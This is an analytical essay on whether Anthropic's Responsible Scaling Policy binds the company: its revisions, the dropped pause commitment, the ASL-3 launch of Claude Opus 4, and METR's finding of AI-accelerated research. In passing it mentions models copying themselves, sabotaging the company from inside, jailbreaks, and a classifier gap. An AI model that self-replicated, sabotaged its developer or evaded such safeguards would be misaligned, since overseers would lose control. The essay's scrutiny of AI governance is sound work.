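# Does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy constrain Anthropic's own decisions?

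## What the policy promised, and what it would mean for it to constrain Anthropic

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy that explains how the company will manage the risk that one of its models causes a catastrophe. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic issued version 1.0 on September 19, 2023 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

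ARC Evals, an outside research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it as a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions deploying or scaling further would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

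Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did much of the drafting. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, he said he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it over three months, and that a co-founder had spent half. He said such a policy was needed because AI improves predictably overall, while particular skills, including dangerous ones, arrive without warning. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of sprouting a rocket booster. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind.

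### How the 2023 design worked

The policy is built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place.

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to stronger safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems such as a chess program and required nothing. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and its contemporaries. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs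 of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training its first ASL-3 model.

Each level had containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures mostly protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model), while deployment measures limit what users can get out of it. Anthropic had to have the containment measures ready before it continued training and the deployment measures ready before release. The commitment that drew the most attention, printed in bold on the second page, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale exceeded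 its ability to meet the safety procedures.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test a model for warning signs of dangerous abilities, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, every three months and every time the model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique.) The company aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If the last clean test came at 100 units and the model crossed the warning threshold immediately afterwards, the danger threshold would be near 600. The next test would come at 400, which leaves some room.

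The test at 400 comes back positive. If ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic turns it on and keeps training. If it isn't, Anthropic pauses training and investigates, and what happens next depends on what it finds:

- The test was too cautious and the model is nowhere near dangerous. Anthropic writes a better test, amends the policy and resumes.
- The model really is close to the line. Training stays paused until the ASL-3 containment measures are in place.
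- The model has already crossed the line. Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and the chief executive and the head of information security meet to decide, among other things, whether to delete them.

Suppose the company finishes its security work four months later and completes the model. Leading experts, working with people skilled at prompting, must then attack the model with its safeguards on. The company can release it only if they fail to get seriously useful help with weapons. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

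As written, this procedure is demanding, and parts of it remove obvious excuses. In a footnote, for example, Anthropic ruled out treating a rival's equally dangerous model as a reason to relax its own safeguards. But Anthropic also writes the tests, runs them and decides whether a positive result was a false alarm. It can also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose that board. There are decent reasons for this arrangement, since a badly designed test shouldn't halt a company for months. Still, the outcome in the example depends entirely on the judgment of the party that would lose most from a pause.

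### Three tests of constraint

People arguing about whether the RSP "binds" Anthropic tend to conflate three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Under the counterfactual test, the policy constrains Anthropic if the company trains, protects or releases its models differently than it would have without the policy. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it, so the most useful evidence is a decision that disadvantaged the company and that commercial interest doesn't explain.

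A forcing function is a stated goal or deadline that makes a company do work it would otherwise put off. The policy passes the forcing-function test if people at Anthropic get staff, money and management attention for safety work sooner because of it. It can pass even if no one believes the company would stop training, because the prospect of embarrassment over missing a public target may be enough.

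The policy passes the enforcement test if someone other than Anthropic's management can make the company comply, whether that is a court, a regulator, or a board or trustees willing to overrule the executives.

A policy can be an effective forcing function without constraining a company's release decisions. Suppose a company promises not to release its next model without a misuse filter that blocks 99 percent of attacks. The head of safety uses the promise to hire ten engineers in January instead of June. By the launch date the filter blocks 90 percent, about what the company's largest customers were already insisting on. Management changes the promise to 90 percent and launches on schedule. The promise worked as a forcing function because it moved hiring forward by five months. It fails the counterfactual test because, without it, the company would have released the same model on the same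 day with about the same protection to satisfy its customers. It fails the enforcement test because nobody could stop management from changing the number. Management also changed it the only time that safety conflicted with the schedule, which is the situation a pause clause exists for.

### Claims from inside Anthropic that the policy binds

Anthropic used strong language from the start. In version 1.0, the company called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's 2023 statement supporting the British government's plans, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally. A government official reading that statement would have had no reason to think the commitment depended on what other companies did.

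At the summit, Amodei advised other companies to tell their staff clearly that missing an RSP deadline would delay both training new models and releasing products. He said Anthropic's security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had already had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. He also called the RSP a formal directive of the board, which he described as ultimately accountable to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The hiring claim is the most concrete, and it is evidence that the policy pushed Anthropic to act. However, it is the chief executive's own account, given without figures six or seven weeks after the policy came out.

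Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research scientist who had helped draft the policy, made the fullest argument of any staff member. Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), Hubinger replied that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. People with no such condition, he argued, want a stop rather than a pause, which he thought unrealistic for the time being. He also expected companies to accept such terms more readily than an immediate halt, because the strictest terms would apply only to later, more powerful models, and companies give up future value more easily than present value.

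At the end of Hubinger's scenario, companies whose models might be capable of seizing control would have to show that they understood those models' inner workings, or they would "get blocked on scaling". By then, governments have turned the voluntary policies into law, so the block would be legally required. A reader who reviewed the essay in 2025 objected that voluntary RSPs alone were unlikely to make companies pause and that the title therefore overstated the case. Hubinger replied that he had stressed regulation about as strongly as possible. He had, which means that his best case for RSPs as pauses relied on government enforcement that Anthropic's own policy did not have.

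For some time, Anthropic continued to describe the policy as a commitment. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "our commitments have held up pretty well", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 then, so the company had not yet had to apply the commitments to the case they were written for. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still summarized the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

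### Commitments as drafts

The people who invented the framework were more guarded. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and that good rules based on testing would take a lot of work and iteration. Christiano, whom Anthropic credits in version 1.0, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action by companies "isn't enough". On this view, an early RSP is mainly practice for regulation. Companies find out which tests and safeguards work, and governments can then copy them and hire people who have worked on them.

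Karnofsky described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He expected companies to try out voluntary commitments for one or two years, followed by formal standards and outside audits, and finally regulation. Until then, he wrote, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) makes a similar case for releasing early and improving later. Karnofsky is not a neutral source. He disclosed in 2024 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He started working there full time in January 2025, though his doubts about voluntary commitments predate that job.

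Anthropic itself wrote when it announced the policy that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary", and at the summit Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation.

Everyone expected revisions, but they had not settled how much a revision could take away. Deleting the promise to pause is a different kind of change from replacing a poor bioweapons test with a better one, which leaves the promise intact. METR did allow for something close to deleting it. It suggested that a developer might reserve the right to continue scaling if others were rushing ahead and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A developer using that clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's version 1.0 had a narrower clause, under which the company could "envisage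 a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Otherwise, Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or a modified test.

### The dispute over the mast

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral pause commitment in version 3.0. Karnofsky, who had led work on the new version, defended the change in a personal capacity. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always signaled that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the RSP effort, which aimed to create forcing functions, try out practices that regulators could adopt and build agreement about the risks. But he accepted that people had easily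 come away with the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its freedom to change course, and wrote that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, answered that it had been much more than an impression. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way, and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. None of them, he said, had told him that the commitment depended on other companies making the same one. He pointed to a 2023 exchange in which a critic found the conditions for a pause unclear, and Hubinger brushed the criticism aside by quoting the bold sentence from the second page. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed that it could never change. Karnofsky said he was surprised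 at how few specifics people had offered about who had promised what.

Most of Habryka's evidence is his own recollection of private conversations, which outsiders cannot check, but the published record supports him fairly well. Anthropic put the pause commitment in bold, called it binding and unilateral, and told readers to expect incremental changes. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could amend the policy from the first version, but that version's emergency clause is much narrower than the general escape route he describes. Habryka's complaint is about a promise that people relied on, and he does not think Anthropic should have kept the old terms. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the revision, quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying that the company should never have published it.

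A company that can rewrite its promise may still find it hard to do so, and that difficulty is a kind of constraint. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, and by his account the process took a year and a lot of effort. The resistance he describes came from inside Anthropic and did not prevent the change.

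## How the commitments have changed, and how outside assessors judge them

Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice, as version 2.0 in October 2024 and as version 3.0 in February 2026, with smaller edits after each. Some changes made the policy stricter, but most changes to the rules on when Anthropic would have to stop training or hold back a release made those rules looser. This loosening began well before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. The table's last column mentions Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has since 2026 assessed the dangers of its models and explained why it is going ahead despite them.

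| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 onward (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often Anthropic assesses models | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
| What the decision rests on | Tests specified in advance | A written case that the model is well below the threshold | A Risk Report weighing risks against benefits |
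| Model shows early signs of being able to copy itself | ASL-3 safeguards | More testing and faster preparation | No separate threshold |
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Interim measures of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | A promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | No loosening except in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards if it admits the overall risk and lobbies for regulation | The higher safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

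### October 2024: arguments in place of tests

Under version 1.0, Anthropic specified its tests in advance and its board approved them. In version 2.0 it replaced them with an "affirmative case", a written argument that a model is far enough below each capability threshold to need no stronger safeguards. As Anthropic described the procedure in its March 2025 text, staff have to do four things:

- Work out who could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and how.
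- Test whether the model has the skills those people would need from it.
- Try to draw out those skills with the tools a realistic attacker would have, on a version without safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.
- Estimate how much the results will improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic can't make the case that a model is below the threshold, it acts as though the model had crossed it. This is stricter than the old rule in one respect, because doubt alone now triggers ASL-3 safeguards. But an argument is easier to slant than a test score. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough, and the board learns of their decision before release. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and because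 its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That explanation seems right but incomplete.

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a list of four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had changed its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level of capability. For three of the four, Anthropic's remedy included changing the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests, clarified the wording on autonomy tests, and dropped the fixed buffer.

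Anthropic judged the risk from all four lapses to be minimal, and a three-day delay is trivial. The buffer mattered more, because without it a model might be tested only after it had become dangerous. Anthropic now admitted that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The original promise to stop short of danger had therefore depended on a measurement that nobody could make.

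Anthropic also weakened the threshold for autonomous replication (a model copying itself). Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded at half of a list of relevant tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 made the threshold a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would run further tests and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. The company said that models at this level didn't need the full safeguards. The change was defensible, since Anthropic had written in 2023 that such a model would probably be unable to persist in the real world. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI research, which version 1.0 had only sketched for ASL-4.

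The ASL-3 requirements became less specific. Anthropic replaced a list of particular measures with a description of the result it wanted, which for deployment was robustness against persistent attempts at misuse. Experts attacking the model no longer had to fail outright; instead, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. It wrote in a footnote that it was not setting the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. A company can improve its defenses faster under a rule like that, but an outsider will find it much harder to say that the company has broken it.

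The most consequential change, in another footnote, covered the case where a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Version 1.0 had ruled out that justification, so Karnofsky's claim that the policy always allowed for this situation describes version 1.0 poorly. It is a fair description of version 2.0, although that version still opened by calling the policy a public commitment.

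### March 2025: the next level stays undefined

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. This was meant to keep the company from reaching a new level of danger without rules for the next. Hubinger relied on the promise when he defended the policy, saying that Anthropic had committed to develop, by the time it reached ASL-3, conditions that would halt further scaling.

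Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold in two. It still committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

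The new text had more thresholds than the old one but defined the required safeguards less fully. Anthropic said the higher thresholds would require ASL-4 safeguards, most of which it planned to explain later. It never fully defined ASL-4, and Version 3.0 has no such level. In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

### February 2026: plans for Anthropic, recommendations for everyone

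In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks all leading developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

For the dangers Anthropic already deals with, its own commitments are close to what it recommends for the industry. If a model can help an amateur make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry too. The two differ more for more dangerous models, such as one that can automate Anthropic's research or double the pace of AI progress. For the industry, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that nobody, from state-backed hackers to the developer's own chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe,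 and that the model would not cause one itself. Its own plans for that stage are ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, better internal attack-testing, and Risk Reports with outside review. These measures would help, but Anthropic does not promise that they would be enough.

Many of these plans appear in more detail in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it can't meet it. By April 2, 2026, it had met two of the first goals by launching the security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both are easy to verify, but they provide little evidence of how the company will treat a goal that interferes with a product.

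Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause commitment was a collective action problem, in which every company would be safer if all were careful, but a company that is careful alone loses out. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also drew on its experience. It said its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, since its models passed most quick biology tests but this did not prove that they were dangerous. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone. RAND, an American research institute, had written that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

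### What Appendix A still requires

Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. In version 3.4, these promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated R&D threshold.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
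- **All competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor who has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

Under another clause, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

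Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have models past the threshold, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival's safeguards are poor. So Anthropic has not promised to delay, however dangerous its own model is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the appendix leaves out the case of a strong competitor with weaker safety, which he called the most likely case.

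From October 2024, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was below a threshold. Under Appendix A, uncertainty instead frees it from a duty to delay, which applies only if it can show that its competitors are far behind or uniformly careful. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In April 2026 it added, in what it called a clarification, that it remains free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that the appendix mostly signals intentions and that its "downsides and upsides" are both pretty low.

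### Does the argument justify the change?

The collective action problem is real, because a promise to stop no matter what anyone else does could hand the lead to the least careful company and make the world less safe. But Anthropic's promise had not been that strict since October 2024, when it added the footnote about rivals, which already covered a careless competitor at or near a threshold. In 2026, Anthropic mainly gave up the duty to hold back when no such competitor was there yet, along with the starting assumption that it would hold back unless it could point to one. Anthropic said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

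Karnofsky's answer to this doesn't depend on competition alone. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the highest thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards by then without something like a pause, possibly lasting years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thought that invoking the footnote would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as it was inconvenient to keep them.

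This argument is stronger than the one about competition, and more uncomfortable. It suggests that people inside Anthropic expected the old commitment to constrain the company, and that the company found it hard to assess its own models neutrally when the result could hurt its business. Mowshowitz relays a commenter's objection that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. Anthropic could have dealt with the pressure by having someone else do the measuring. It did move toward outside review of its Risk Reports, but mostly it responded by removing the requirement to pause.

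Anthropic could also have reversed the burden of proof by promising to pause unless it had good evidence that a careless rival was close. Karnofsky rejects this kind of promise because Anthropic knows too little about its competitors and might have to make a very damaging pause that nobody thought wise. That is a fair concern about how to word the promise, but a weaker reason for having no duty to delay in the most likely case.

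Much of this was foreseen in 2023. METR's original proposal discussed careful companies slowing down while others rushed ahead. Anthropic says it recognized at the time that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and hoped governments would have stepped in by then. Karnofsky already doubted that anyone could protect a model from state hackers if powerful AI came soon, but assumed companies would "figure something out". He adds that the poor outlook for regulation was not new in 2026. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like".

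The ambiguity of the tests was harder to predict than the competitive pressure. Anthropic knew in 2023 that such testing was in its infancy, but it still expected that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments. A long period in which Anthropic can prove neither safety nor danger undermines that plan. Competition was foreseeable, but the 2023 promise made almost no allowance for it, and nothing Anthropic learned later about competition was surprising enough to excuse such strong wording.

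### How outside readers judged version 3.0

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work on frontier AI policy at the AI governance research organization GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction to the policy was "rather negative" but that they viewed it more favorably after closer study. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny that a frank Risk Report won't bring. They worry about this less than some critics do, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company won't keep.

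They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had, and they value the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic is proceeding. They mainly object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest easy commitments Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also think that a company that blames collective action problems should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

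Mowshowitz is harsher about the new policy. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but finds nothing in the new policy that would stop a release, since Anthropic promises strong arguments and then judges their strength itself. He prefers fixed safety levels, under which the company would have had to do what it had agreed or admit that it hadn't. He also regrets the loss of practical preparations for a pause, such as the 2023 promise to plan the company's finances around one. He concludes that the new policy depends on trust in Anthropic's leaders, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

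Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy's text forces Anthropic to write a good Risk Report or set demanding goals. He thinks the old threat of a pause mattered less than people suppose. In his account, things got done because everyone in the company knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who put it at risk met resistance. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to have a similar effect, and would rather have outsiders compare companies' reports than the wording of their policies.

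He has a point about wording. A policy's grade measures what a company has agreed to be held to, and is poor evidence of what the company does. Someone who graded only the documents would have marked Anthropic down sharply in February 2026, although the rewrite did not change its existing protections. They would also have given version 1.0 good marks for its testing rules without knowing that Anthropic was failing to meet some of them. That became known only because the company reported it.

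The policy's wording determines what outsiders can check. Anthropic could admit in 2024 to being three days late because version 1.0 set a time limit in months. Much of version 3.0 depends on whether an argument is strong or a competitor is close, and Anthropic's officers usually decide that. An outsider can disagree with such a decision but will rarely be able to show that it broke the policy.

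## What Anthropic did when a threshold came into play

Anthropic released every Claude model under ASL-2 until May 2025, so the stricter parts of the policy had little effect on its products. On May 22, it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. The threshold covered a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged this by comparing what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. It conceded in a footnote that the comparison "is hard to make in practice".

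Nobody can responsibly run that experiment from start to finish, so Anthropic tests parts of the work. Opus 4 did better on these tests than earlier models, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Under version 2.2 of the policy, that doubt alone was enough to require ASL-3 safeguards.

ASL-2 security only had to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and many of Anthropic's employees, though not against a state program aimed specifically at the company. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with weapons. It also set up exemptions for trusted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block.

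Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The classifiers also use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But the company announced no delay to the launch, and the classifiers are meant to block help with weapons such as nerve agents, which few paying customers want.

Supporters of the policy treat this episode as their best evidence. The test results were ambiguous, and no outsider could have proved Anthropic wrong if it had declared the model safe. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say, and they chose the answer that cost money. This is a good argument that the policy worked as a forcing function, and Anthropic also counts that among its past successes. Safeguards like these take months to build, and they were ready when the tests became inconclusive.

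Anthropic's classifiers did not work as well as the company thought. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, reports that the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that it had not noticed at the time.

The launch is weaker evidence that the policy would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard on launch day, but it had rewritten part of that standard eight days earlier.

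### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, made one substantive change. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop insiders who were either "sophisticated" or compromised by a state. Previously, it had excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

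Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold was about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. The policy also required ASL-3 security for models that could automate entry-level research. With those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't involve theft.

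Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this kind of access, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its staff may not be secure against criminals.

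Anthropic's argument about weapons is somewhat persuasive, although a single thief who published the weights would give many people a model without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had reviewed in October 2024 which attackers ASL-3 should cover, and its point about jailbreaks and theft would have been just as valid then.

Suppose Anthropic's security met the old wording except that an engineer with access could have stolen the weights. Under its own procedure, Anthropic would have needed interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, or it would have had to delete them. It also could not have trained comparable or stronger models until it fixed the problem. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic was in this position, but if it was, the policy let it avoid these requirements simply by changing the wording, which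 it did. The policy probably got Anthropic to build most of ASL-3 but let it decide how much was enough.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

In 2026 the question was whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. This matters because faster AI research could bring the dangers covered by all the other thresholds sooner.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the automated R&D threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. This second way counts only if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

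Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9×. A company progressing at double that rate would achieve 9 × 9, or 81×, in one year rather than 18×.

This is a demanding test. If compute keeps growing at 3× a year, better algorithms have to supply the other 27×, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers have to speed up by more than that, because they also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labor and experimental compute matter equally, tripling output through labor alone takes nine times the labor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, does a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates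 that researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain it as the easy ideas run out.

### From February to November 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that automated AI research had become harder to rule out. METR (2026) agreed with that month's Risk Report that the risk was very low, but found the evidence, including a small staff survey, inadequate.

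Anthropic then revised the definition twice. In April it made changes, which it described as partly substantive, to better reflect its underlying intent. In July it addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown, such as a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the pace of progress. The tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them, but progress would not have visibly sped up. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

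The July change ruled out one way of reaching the threshold while Anthropic was getting close to it, which looks bad coming after the insider exclusion. But the new definition is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, and Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration by "less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With the policy's illustrative baseline, that would be a scale-up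 of about 76× in a year, compared with the 81× that counts as doubling.

The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

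METR published that review on November 5, together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main public analysis, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about the benchmarks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

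METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic's unreleased models were important to the finding. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, but the internal ones make that explanation hard to defend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

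Cotra concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Brinsa.

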